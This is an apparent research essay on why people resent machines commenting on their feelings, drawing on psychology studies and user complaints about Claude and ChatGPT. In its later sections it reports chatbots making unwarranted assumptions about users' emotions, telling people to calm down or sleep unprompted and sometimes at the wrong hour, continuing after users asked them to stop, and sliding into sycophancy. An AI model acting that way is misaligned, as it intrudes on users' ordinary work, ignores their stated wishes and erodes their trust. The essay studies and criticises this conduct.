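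But Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues mainly measured comfort, meaning how heard or supported people felt. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* came closer to measuring trust. It asked 1,050 people to rate medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. The AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and ratings of reliability by 0.28, both fairly small effects. A lack of human effort can explain the drop in empathy, but advice about a rash is no less accurate because it took little effort to produce. Some of the label effect is therefore probably a general doubt about AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with an AI did no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. A lack of effort doesn't easily explain that result either, since the human would presumably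 have spent time on the advice.

### Judging effort from the text

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) truthfully told participants who had written each reply and let them choose the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died, then drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". People chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third.

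Participants nevertheless rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study. The human replies in that study came from undergraduate research assistants. When the researchers used replies from crisis responders and other people with a talent for empathy, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points. The ratings may favour the AI somewhat, because participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen, and some may have picked the AI when they expected it to do well.

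Participants also rated the effort the AI put into its replies 0.61 points higher on a five-point scale. A model writes such a reply in seconds, so they seem to have judged effort from the text. This supports the idea that a remark can appear to have taken effort when it didn't. In the second study, though, each extra point of perceived effort went with a full extra point of rated empathy for human replies but only 0.59 points for AI replies.

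Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose scoring chatbots on this basis. Their method treats features of the text as stand-ins for cost, including emotional language and details from the user's own message, so "your mom's surgery" counts for more than "that situation". The score is

Appropriateness = 10 − |demand − *α* × supply|

Demand is how much empathy the user's message calls for, supply is how much the reply contains, and *α* is a number below 1 that reflects people's tendency to discount a machine's empathy. If *α* is 0.8 and the demand is 8, the ideal supply is 10. The formula implies that a chatbot should make up for users' scepticism by expressing more empathy than a person would.

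Juan and colleagues have not yet tested the score on real conversations, and some users would probably hate the result. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for stress, one participant wrote, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying." Another found a message "kind" even though they knew it was automated. The formula uses the same discount for both, but more sympathy might please the second person and drive the first away.

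### How much of the gap validation closes

Li and Shih, in *Managing Anger*, tested whether acknowledging a feeling can offset the AI label effect. Their analysis covers 1,208 employed US adults, who each wrote at least 80 words about a work incident that had made them angry and then exchanged messages with GPT-4o. Some knew they were messaging an AI, while others believed they were messaging Emily Carter, a human expert for whom the researchers had fabricated a LinkedIn profile.

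In every conversation, the chatbot tried to help the person see the incident differently, for example by considering that a rude colleague might have personal problems. In half of the conditions, it also validated the person's emotion by naming it, affirming it and claiming to share it. One example in its instructions was "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well."

Participants rated their anger before and after the conversation. Afterwards, they also rated from 1 to 7 how well it had helped them regulate their anger.

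| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived success without validation | 3.44 | 4.03 | 0.58 |
| Perceived success with validation | 3.82 | 4.30 | 0.48 |
| Fall in anger without validation | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Fall in anger with validation | 1.18 | 1.49 | 0.31 |

(The first gap is not exactly the difference between the two means because of rounding.)

Validation clearly raised the AI's perceived success, to 3.82, which was not significantly below the 4.03 for a supposed human who did not validate. Li and Shih conclude that validation narrows the gap between AI and human support, but this compares an AI that validated with a human who did not. When both validate, the gap is 0.48, about a sixth smaller than the 0.58 when neither does. The margin of error on that change is roughly 0.4 in either direction, given the group sizes and the spread of answers, so validation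 may not have narrowed the gap at all. The gap in anger reduction barely changed.

The remaining gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Li and Shih excluded 87 people who did not believe their human partner was human. This left the less suspicious participants in the human-partner groups.

These are mostly measures of comfort. Participants also rated how much they wanted to continue the conversation, and the AI's average was 3.14 with validation and 2.89 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment included no direct question about trust. But participants saw the validating AI as more expert and did not see it as less objective, so validation at least did not appear to damage its credibility.

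Displaying competence may build trust more directly. *Watching AI Think* (2026) studied chatbots that display their "thinking" before they answer. When the displayed thinking was emotionally supportive, users' ratings of the chatbot's empathy averaged 55.6, compared with 45.8 when it displayed no thinking. When the thinking emphasised expertise, ratings of understanding and trust averaged 71.6, compared with 61.7.

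### Feelings people express and feelings machines guess

Most of the favourable results for machines concern feelings that people had just expressed. Klein's players rated their frustration on the computer, and participants in Li and Shih's experiment wrote a detailed account of their anger. They had good reason to expect a response, and the machine did not have to infer their feelings from a sensor. In the human studies, people commented on a frown or a grin that nobody had asked them to interpret. Those comments are much like the remarks a car or a watch would make, which are harder to get right than replies to feelings the user has already expressed.

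Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and their colleagues developed an emotion-sensitive version of AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. The new version inferred boredom, confusion and frustration from students' faces, posture and dialogue, and responded with encouragement. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from it than from the ordinary version, but students who already knew more did not gain in the same way. The experiment measured learning, so it provides little evidence about whether students trusted the tutor. It does suggest that the same remark can help people who are struggling without helping others.

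Guessing at a feeling also creates problems that replying to an expressed one does not. People may find it eerie when a machine mentions something they had not expressed, and the guess may be wrong. When a person tells someone calm that she seems stressed, the mistake is forgivable because the speaker gets credit for offering to help. A machine will probably get less of that credit if the listener knows that the offer took no effort. She might still forgive the error if the remark came with something useful, such as a break she was glad to take.

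Repeated mistakes are harder to forgive. Kinni suggests that acknowledging employees' feelings is effective partly because managers so seldom do it. A manager who wrongly tells a cheerful employee that she seems upset will probably do so only once, but the stress detector would make the same mistake 95 times in 1,000 intervals for the calmer person in the earlier example.

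## Why do people resent being told how they feel?

People can resent a remark even when it is correct. In one experiment, a chatbot bluntly told a participant to go to bed instead of watching television. The participant knew the advice was right but reported wanting to watch "just to spite the algorithm".

Inaccuracy can't fully explain why people resent being told how they feel. They may hear the remark as an order, dislike a machine doing something they think of as human, or worry about what happens to the information. Designers need to know which reason applies, because a softer tone might calm someone who feels bossed around but do nothing for someone who doesn't want a machine to measure her feelings at all.

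### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something will want to protect that freedom when someone threatens it. His theory predicts that the urge will be stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat is greater. People can restore the freedom by doing what someone told them not to do, or get some relief by turning against whoever threatened it. For example, a man may want a second slice of cake more after his doctor forbids it.

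Brehm did not think anyone could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from behaviour. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen argued that reactance is a blend of anger and counter-arguing, both of which researchers can measure. Participants read a message, rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated it made them feel, and write down what they were thinking. Coders then count the thoughts that argue against the message. Participants also answer separate questions about whether the message tried to pressure or manipulate them, because reactance should appear only when people perceive a threat to their freedom.

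*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) used the questions about anger and threat but did not count counter-arguments. The study asked 158 US adults to imagine that they were about to break a resolution to change a habit. One scenario described a person with high blood pressure who had decided to eat better but was planning a large fast-food meal. Participants typed the plan to a chatbot, and GPT-4o wrote a reply in one of three styles.

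The direct chatbot told participants what they should not do and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative, and sometimes added that it respected their choice. The third used what Cox and colleagues call verbal leakage, in which it seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, as when it called a new television "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase". Each participant had one conversation about a personal matter, such as diet or sleep, and another about something that affects society, such as flying or voting.

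| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers reporting no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers reporting a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

These results are close to what reactance theory predicts. The polite chatbot made people less angry than the other two did, and three times as many people said they would change their plans after using it as after using the direct one. Some of that advantage may come from giving reasons rather than from politeness, though, because the polite chatbot often mentioned health or savings, while the direct chatbot's instructions didn't require it to give reasons. The anger was also mild in every group, perhaps because participants weren't deciding about a real dinner.

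Politeness also had drawbacks. Participants called the polite chatbot bland and generic, and one expected to forget what it had said. A few still found it patronising, including one who thought it "sounded like a parent telling you not to". A participant in the direct group made almost the same complaint, writing "I don't want a technological parent". Politeness evidently reduces the feeling of being managed but does not always remove it.

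Telling people they are free to refuse may work better than being polite. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people made a direct request and then added that the listener could refuse. Listeners found this less threatening than either a direct request alone or a polite one, and more of them complied. Some of the machines described earlier offer only part of this freedom. Cisco's "Later" button, for instance, lets a worker choose when to take the break but implies that she will take it eventually.

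A machine's social cues can also make people more or less resistant to its orders. In a study of dietary advice by Ghazali and colleagues, commanding language provoked more reactance as text on a screen than from a robot with non-verbal cues. But Roubroeks and colleagues found that a more human-like messenger provoked more reactance to messages about sustainability, especially when it used controlling language. The studies differ in topic and design, so they don't show whether social cues would help a machine that comments on stress.

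None of the messages in *Polite But Boring?* mentioned the participant's feelings. "You seem stressed" neither forbids nor recommends anything, so it is not obvious what freedom it threatens. The listener may infer advice, as when a driver hears "you seem tired" as an instruction to stop. Or she may regard deciding how she feels as a freedom in its own right. In that case, remarks about anger are especially awkward, because objecting heatedly would seem to confirm them.

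Unsolicited remarks should provoke more reactance than requested ones, since Cox and colleagues cite research in which people resisted a machine's commands less when they expected it to be forceful. But the experiments on wording did not compare unsolicited remarks with requested ones.

### Emotion as human territory

Research on the uncanny valley offers a different explanation. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human and suddenly seem eerie. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) proposes that the eeriness comes from the mind people think they see in the robot. On this account, people regard feeling as essential to humans and absent from machines, so a machine that appears to feel is unnerving.

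*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes one of the experiments behind this idea. People found a computer more unnerving when they read that it could feel hunger and fear than when they read that it could only plan and act, although it looked the same. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found the same order with written descriptions of robots. A robot that could feel seemed eeriest, followed by one that could plan ahead, then one that was only a tool.

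But a machine can comment on someone's emotions without appearing to have any of its own. Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, came closer to this case by having 92 people watch two characters talk in virtual reality. According to ZME Science, the characters stood in a plaza and discussed the exhausting heat, and the woman complained about her lack of free time and a friend who was late. Every participant heard the same emotional, empathic dialogue.

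In Stein and Ohler's study, people who believed that the characters were autonomous AIs found them eerier than people who believed that humans controlled them. The two groups gave similar ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked, so appearance can't explain the difference. The researchers connect the eeriness to a threat to human distinctiveness, because people regard empathy and social understanding as especially human.

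The experiment leaves some doubt about what disturbed people. The woman expressed frustration of her own, so viewers may have reacted to a machine that seemed to have emotions rather than to one that recognised them. They were also only watching, and neither character said anything about how the viewers felt.

In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) distinguished having emotions from detecting them. In their first experiment, 335 people read about Ellix, an imaginary robot with more than 100 sensors. One group read that Ellix could detect what people think, such as whether they know the answer to a question. Another read that it could detect what people feel, such as whether they are anxious when answering. A control group read about the same sensors but no ability to read minds.

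Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out the robot made them feel on a scale from 1 to 7. The thought detector averaged 4.01, the emotion detector 3.37 and the ordinary robot 3.50. A second experiment with 536 people left out the ordinary robot and found nearly the same gap, with averages of 4.08 for the thought detector and 3.38 for the emotion detector. In both experiments, the difference between the two detectors was about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small.

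These results count against the idea that people find emotion reading eerie in itself. People rated the emotion detector no eerier than the ordinary robot, although the margin of error allows a difference of about a third of a point. Grundke and colleagues suggest that people are used to others noticing their emotions and to hiding them when necessary, but have never had to guard against someone reading their thoughts. The pattern is the opposite for machines with minds of their own, which people find eerier if they can feel than if they can think.

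However, thoughts and feelings can be hard to tell apart. The researchers excluded 39 people from the first experiment for confusing the two kinds of detector. A remark about feelings can also easily become one about thoughts. "You seem tired" describes a state that anyone in the room might notice, but a chatbot that tells someone she is looking for an excuse to give up is making a claim about her thoughts. If the results for Ellix carry over, she should find the second remark eerier even if it is correct.

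Some evidence suggests that people can resent a machine more when it is right. Grundke and colleagues cite a study by Kang and Sundar in which people judged a robot more harshly when it understood human sarcasm than when it didn't. A fear of losing what is distinctive about humans would explain this, since a machine that fails at a human skill doesn't threaten that distinctiveness. But Ellix's ability to detect emotions did not make people significantly more concerned about human identity, so the explanation has mixed support.

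Karl MacDorman, who has long studied the uncanny valley, has challenged experiments that rely on describing a machine's mind. People who read that a robot can feel have little else to judge it by, so the description may matter far more than it would if the robot were in front of them. MacDorman tested this with a meta-regression, a method for combining experiments and identifying features that explain why their results differ. According to Jang and colleagues, he found that how eerie a machine seemed often depended more on its appearance than on the feelings attributed to it. When participants had something physical to look at, describing the machine as able to feel made a negligible difference.

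The criticism also applies to the Ellix experiments, since participants only read a text and had to imagine the robot. It matters less for many of the machines that comment on feelings, because chatbots and dashboards have no body that could look almost human. MacDorman accepts that beliefs about a machine's mind remain important for AI without a body, so his results give more reason to doubt the explanation for humanoid robots than for chatbots.

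### Losing control of the information

People may object to an AI's reading of their emotions because of where that information could end up. Some people in Grill and Andalibi's interviews disliked the prospect of accurate emotion recognition, so kinder wording or better software probably wouldn't help them.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026 about four services. One was an AI agent that noticed when people were overwhelmed with work and suggested breaks. The others raised the alarm when an elderly parent fell, gave directions to confused hospital visitors, and alerted hospital staff when a patient was in distress. Participants assumed that the agent performed at least as well as an average person, so doubts about accuracy should have influenced their answers less.

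The agent that suggested breaks was the least popular of the four. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, people's willingness to seek it out averaged 0.53 when it was a chatbot and 0.49 when it was an autonomous robot. The fall alarm averaged 0.71 and 0.67. This may partly reflect need, since a parent's fall is more serious than a missed break. But participants were also more inclined to avoid the break agent, with averages of 0.41 as a chatbot and 0.43 as a robot, compared with 0.27 and 0.29 for the fall alarm.

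Even those averages are below neutral, so the public does not seem especially hostile to such machines. Participants were also much happier for others to have the service than to use it themselves, giving the chatbot version 0.74 on that question. When asked an open-ended question about their concerns, 36.5% reported none, 16.5% mentioned data privacy, and 16.5% worried that such agents would reduce human connection. The sample may be more relaxed about AI than the general public, because half of them used a chatbot every day.

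People became much more protective when Mathur and colleagues asked what a robot in their home could record and keep. If it stored the data locally, 76.5% would let it use their speech while they were interacting with it, but only 23% would let it listen continuously, and only 9% would if the data went to the cloud. Video was less acceptable than speech in every case.

This is a serious problem for unprompted remarks. A home robot has to monitor someone when she isn't using it to detect that she is overwhelmed before she speaks to it, and at least three-quarters of participants did not agree to that. A chatbot that comments on the tone of a message needs only what the user has just typed. Its remark may still annoy her, but it doesn't reveal that the chatbot was monitoring her when she thought it was idle.

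These were stated preferences about imaginary products, and people often accept in practice what they reject in a survey. The survey also did not measure resentment of any particular remark. It does show that people's objections depend on details of recording and storage that are unrelated to the machine's wording.

### Comparing the explanations

These explanations can all be true at once, and the same person might feel bossed around, unnerved and watched. But each explanation suggests a different way to reduce her resentment.

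| Source of resentment | Politer wording | Silencing remarks while measurement continues | Giving the person control of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | Helps | Helps | Has little effect |
| Machine intruding on something human | May make it worse | Helps a little | Has little effect |
| Loss of privacy and control | Has little effect | Has little effect | Helps |

Researchers have found good support for the prediction that politer wording reduces reactance to advice about behaviour. It is less certain whether this also holds for a bare remark such as "you seem upset". An experiment could test this by varying the wording of the remark and the presence of advice separately.

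Politer wording could make the second problem worse, because polite language about emotions tends to sound caring, and people see caring as a human trait. Indirect support comes from Jang and colleagues, who gave 193 university students a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a person. The counsellor disclosed either nothing about itself, a little about its experiences, or deep emotions of its own.

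Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and less close when it disclosed a lot. Their ratings of the human-like one generally rose as it disclosed more. Students did not judge the deeper disclosures more inappropriate, so embarrassment at an overfamiliar counsellor doesn't seem to explain the drop. However, the counsellor was talking about its own feelings, and a chatbot can comment on a user's feelings, for example by saying "that sounds exhausting", without claiming to have any itself.

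Other evidence suggests that people don't generally find emotional skill in a machine threatening. In Li and Shih's experiment on workplace anger, people thought the AI helped them more when it validated their feelings, even though it also claimed to share them. Mathur and colleagues found that people who considered current AI socially intelligent were less inclined to avoid it, with a correlation of −0.35. People who already like AI may simply give it more credit, but if fear of emotionally capable machines were widespread, the correlation should be positive.

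The survey by Mathur and colleagues can also help separate the second explanation from the third, because a human operator remotely controlled some of its robots. An operator should make the service more acceptable if people mainly resent a machine doing human work, but less acceptable if they mainly want privacy, since a stranger can then see into their home.

The results favour the privacy explanation. Willingness to seek out the robot that suggests breaks fell from 0.49 to 0.43 when a person operated it. Under every storage arrangement, participants were also less willing to let an operated robot record them. The hospital robot that reports distress scored 0.53 with or without an operator, which makes sense if privacy is the concern, because the patient knows that the care team will hear about her distress either way. However, people might feel differently about a friend or a nurse than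 about a remote operator.

There is less evidence that control over data reduces resentment. Grundke and colleagues recommend that mind-reading machines not share their results with third parties. They expect this to reassure users, but did not test it. In online experiments by Julia Stapels and colleagues (2023), people trusted a social robot more and were more willing to confide in it when its privacy settings were strict. However, the robot did not comment on anyone's feelings, so the experiments do not show whether strict settings would make such a comment easier to accept.

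An off switch can also fail to address what a person resents. Suppose a lorry driver can silence her fatigue alarm, but the system still sends every reading to her employer. Silencing the alarm should satisfy her if she resented the interruption, but it may make things worse if she resented the monitoring, because she no longer knows when the system has classed her as tired.

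## How did users react when chatbots told them to calm down or get some sleep?

In 2025 and 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT complained that the chatbots treated them as unstable, upset or tired when they had come for help with something else. Unlike the people who read about Ellix and only imagined a machine, they were using one to get something done, and its apparent concern got in the way.

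### Claude's reminder in long conversations

A chatbot's behaviour can drift over a long conversation. The model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so after a hundred enthusiastic messages about a user's new theory of physics, its original instructions are a small part of the text it processes. Anthropic tried to counter this with a "long conversation reminder", text that the company added to the user's message once a conversation was long enough.

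Fitzgerald quotes the reminder at length in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Anthropic instructed Claude to skip praise, evaluate the user's ideas critically, and look for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality" in people who might not know they were ill. The same instructions were in Claude's system prompt, the text the model receives at the start of every conversation. The August 2025 version, given in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), also told Claude to voice its concerns openly and to watch for "escalating detachment from reality" even if a conversation began harmlessly.

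Users found out about the reminder because it appeared in the reasoning that Claude can display before it answers. Fitzgerald compares the experience to sitting in a restaurant and hearing the manager tell the waiter over an intercom to stop being friendly to table 7 and watch the customer for signs of problems. One user complained that every long conversation had become "a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are".

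The reminder was an instruction for Claude to assess the user's state, not a claim that the user was ill, and these users were angry before Claude had remarked on anything. The length of the conversation triggered it, not anything the user had said, so someone working on a spreadsheet for three hours could set it off as easily as someone who believed that her television was sending her messages. Users who didn't know this could easily mistake a routine instruction for a judgment about themselves.

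Users also complained that Claude became colder. Fitzgerald describes a user with expertise in AI who is doing theoretical work with Claude, sees the reminder appear, and feels betrayed by a collaborator who has been told to look for flaws. Some of this is hard to sympathise with, since a collaborator who looks for flaws is useful. But a sudden change of manner is unpleasant even when it is an improvement, and the user could see that this one had nothing to do with the quality of her ideas.

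Fitzgerald's article is a heated opinion piece that calls the reminder traumatising but gives no count of the users it describes. Its main remedy, having safety instructions operate out of sight, is also doubtful. Fitzgerald wants users to give explicit consent to monitoring, but they can't consent to monitoring that the company hides from them. Hiding the reminder would spare users the insult, but the assessment would continue.

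Anthropic kept the reminder but changed the guidance around it. The November 9, 2026 version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. It drops the phrase about escalating detachment and adds that reasonable disagreements with Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". That removes one obvious source of false alarms, users who argue back. The change looks like a response to the complaints, though it could equally have come from Anthropic's own testing.

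*The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a post on a user's blog, quotes the revised instructions and calls them "Reasonable in principle" but "Devastating in practice" when Claude applies them without context.

### "Stop. Take a breath."

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), admitted that the old model could sound "cringe" and sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the phrases OpenAI was cutting back.

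"Take a breath" doesn't mention an emotion, but people don't usually say it to someone who is calm, so the user can infer that ChatGPT has classed her as agitated. This is harder to correct than a direct statement like "you seem upset", which she could simply deny, because ChatGPT has only implied it. The phrase is also an order, the kind of wording most likely to provoke reactance.

OpenAI illustrated the change with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began its answer with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not said she felt broken. Such reassurance works like an accusation because it raises the idea that she might be broken. Later in the answer, the model listed some habits that might be holding her back and added that none of them meant she was "unlovable", which she hadn't suggested either.

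GPT-5.3 Instant's reply opened with the reassurance that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and that this usually isn't because something is wrong with them. The opening is still reassuring, but it now refers to "people" instead of "you", so it no longer implies anything about how this user feels. I think this is an improvement that was easy to make.

The rest of the new answer differs less from the old one than OpenAI suggests. One heading is "You might not be the problem", and a line near the end assures the user that her situation is "Not a personal failure". The answer also describes what she wants from a relationship, "Based on how you talk about relationships", and mentions her upcoming move to New York. Her question included neither detail, so the model presumably drew on earlier conversations. A user who disliked the old model's guesses about her feelings might find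 these comments more intrusive because they are more specific.

OpenAI did not explain where the old model's habit came from. One guess is that the model was trained to soothe people in distress and did the same with everyone else because it couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart.

The evidence that users were annoyed is OpenAI's own description of their feedback. The announcement doesn't give figures for complaints about tone or for how much less often the new model makes such assumptions, although it does for the reduction in factual errors (for example, 26.8% on questions in fields like medicine and law when the model could search the web). Still, companies rarely call their own products "cringe" without a reason, so this is decent evidence that the complaint was common enough to matter commercially. OpenAI also reminded users that they can adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in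 the settings, which is useful because people prefer different tones.

### Claude's bedtime advice

By the spring of 2026, Claude was repeatedly telling users to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit describing this, some of them months earlier. Sometimes Claude simply wrote "get some rest", but it told one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…"

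Claude often got the time wrong. One user reported that at around 8:30 in the morning, Claude tended to suggest some rest and offer to pick things up again "in the morning". Users could easily catch this mistake by looking at a clock, whereas people who saw the random E-meter could find excuses for it because they had no independent measure of their mood. Even an accurate clock would not show a model whether the user worked nights or had just woken up.

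Some users found the reminders "thoughtful", while others found them annoying. Users had no dependable way to stop them. Some told Claude directly to stop, and others added an instruction to their settings telling it not to comment on their sleep or energy. Some said this worked, while others said Claude kept commenting.

Users also disagreed about why Claude told them to sleep. Some thought Anthropic had designed the reminders to protect their wellbeing, and others suspected it of trying to save computing power by getting them to log off. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both theories unlikely because Claude does not receive information about how much someone has been using it, and adds that Anthropic had recently secured a large amount of extra computing capacity. Anthropic can also limit how many messages people send, which would save computing power more reliably than reminders to sleep.

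A company might save money when its chatbot tells a user to go to bed, whereas a friend who says the same thing at two in the morning gives up the rest of the conversation. A user who notices this difference has a reason to read the chatbot's concern as self-interest, even if that suspicion is wrong.

Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that the behaviour was "a bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) also described it as a quirk rather than a built-in feature. Outside experts offered Quiroz-Gutierrez several possible causes. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, thought Claude was repeating what people write in similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested that hidden instructions might play a part. He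 also suggested that Claude might start wrapping up when a conversation neared the maximum length it can handle, and that "good night" was a natural way to do so.

Anthropic's prompts offer some support for the explanation based on instructions. Both the August 2025 and the November 2026 versions instruct Claude to try to ensure, in ambiguous cases, that the person is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way". That instruction could encourage remarks about rest even though it doesn't mention sleep. As far as the coverage shows, nobody has published a test of any of these explanations.

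If the habit was a tic, Claude may have produced "get some rest" because the conversation was long, without estimating whether the user was tired. Users who found the comment thoughtful and users who felt watched would then both have been wrong to think Claude had assessed their state.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed Claude's habit of telling users to sleep. The November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 has no instruction about sleep, so any fix probably came through training.

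### Why companies want chatbots to notice distress

Companies also face much more serious complaints about chatbots that failed to detect how users felt, so complaints about being told to calm down or sleep don't show that chatbots should never comment on feelings. In November 2025, two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, sued OpenAI on behalf of users and bereaved families. Other reports described chatbots that encouraged people's delusions by agreeing with them.

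OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of users express suicidal thoughts in a given week and 0.07% send messages that suggest psychosis or mania. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post on both companies' safeguards, argues that these figures are far too low because both problems are much more common in the general population. Either many people don't reveal these problems in their messages or OpenAI's software misses them.

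OpenAI responded by revising its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, to cover mental health in more detail. It reported that the share of replies about suicide that met its standards rose from 77% to 91%. The blog post welcomes the change but points out that the figure measures only whether replies followed OpenAI's rules, which the company may have written partly to avoid blame.

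Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Anthropic also tested how often its models responded appropriately to people who might be suicidal:

| | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
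| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Older models already handled almost all single messages well. They had more trouble with longer conversations, where the risk may emerge gradually. This is a fair argument for something like the long conversation reminder, even though users reacted badly to it. In the last test, Anthropic checked whether the models could change course in real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly.

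A similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, shows what changing course can cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected itself 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushing back, which it found could "sometimes feel excessive to the user". It had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains the lower score. In other words, the company could make a model more willing to challenge people or less irritating, and at least on this test it struggled to do both. (Opus 4.5 did well on Anthropic's other tests of sycophancy, so the trade-off may be milder than these figures suggest.)

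Rarity makes the problem worse, as it did for the stress detector. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI's estimate implies, and that a model recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That would be impressive for a judgement based only on text. If the model comments each time, it will do so to 63 people with these signs and 999 without them, a positive predictive value of about 6%. If the signs were ten times as common, the figure would rise to about 39%, and most of the remarks would still go to people without them.

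Sixteen unnecessary remarks for each correct one may still be worthwhile if the correct one gets someone to a doctor. That depends on how the remark affects the other sixteen people. A banner with a helpline number takes a second of their attention, but a suggestion that they are losing touch with reality could make them leave the conversation and stop trusting the product.

Another advantage of Anthropic's banner is that it implies very little about the user's emotional state. The classifier flags fiction about suicide as well as apparent suicidal thoughts, so a novelist who sees the banner has little reason to think the software has classed her as suicidal. The banner also offers help, whereas "Take a breath" implies that the user is upset and offers almost none.

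### What Anthropic now tells Claude

Anthropic has since written a similar distinction into its guidance. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) tells Claude to avoid "making claims about any individual's mental state, conditions, or motivation, including the user's", because Claude depends on what the user types and cannot verify it. It also says Claude should not speculate about people's motives unless specifically asked, or name a diagnosis the person has not raised.

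Under the same prompt, Claude is still supposed to share its concerns openly if someone shows signs of psychosis or mania. The two instructions are hard to reconcile, because it is hard to express concern about someone's mental health without implying something about their mental state. Claude can partly follow both by talking about what the user has described, for instance by saying that four nights without sleep is worrying and worth raising with a doctor. This avoids labeling the user's mental state and bases the concern on something the user can check.

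Under the September rule, Claude should not tell a programmer that she sounds frustrated or must be exhausted unless she has asked. The newer prompt for Opus 5 does not include this rule. It has instructions to be kind and to make no negative assumptions about people's judgement, and a statement that Claude cannot diagnose anyone, which leaves more room for remarks about ordinary moods. Anthropic also sends some Fable queries to Opus 5 for safety reasons, so one conversation could fall under both sets of instructions.

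In both prompts, Anthropic also warns against reflective listening that "reinforces or amplifies negative experiences or emotions". Reflective listening means repeating a person's feelings back to them, as Klein's program did. Anthropic hasn't forbidden the technique, but it evidently thinks acknowledging a feeling can make it worse.

These prompts are an incomplete guide to what Claude does. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in other chats. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts and found that Claude described rules that appeared nowhere on Anthropic's page. According to an AI-written summary of the changes on Willison's site,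 Anthropic also dropped rules meant to discourage dependence, including one against thanking users for reaching out. Anthropic may have moved such rules elsewhere or decided that the model no longer needed them.

Safety tests don't settle the matter either, because they mostly check whether models show too little concern, rather than too much. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the technical report released with the models, Anthropic reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely addressed by updating the prompt. It also reports that the models very rarely refuse harmless requests. But a model can tell someone to calm down and still answer her question, so measuring refusals would miss what annoyed ChatGPT's users. Anthropic's earlier tests of long conversations about suicide did check whether Claude was "overbearing", and a similar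 check on conversations about ordinary tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet, would be more informative here.

### How common is the resentment?

Public complaints are good evidence of what annoys people. Users objected to having their emotions assessed while they were doing ordinary work, to being reassured about fears they hadn't expressed, and to advice that got the time of day wrong. But complaints are weak evidence of how many people felt this way. Suppose 500 people complained about Claude's bedtime advice. That would be one in ten users if 5,000 had received it, but one in 2,000 if a million had.

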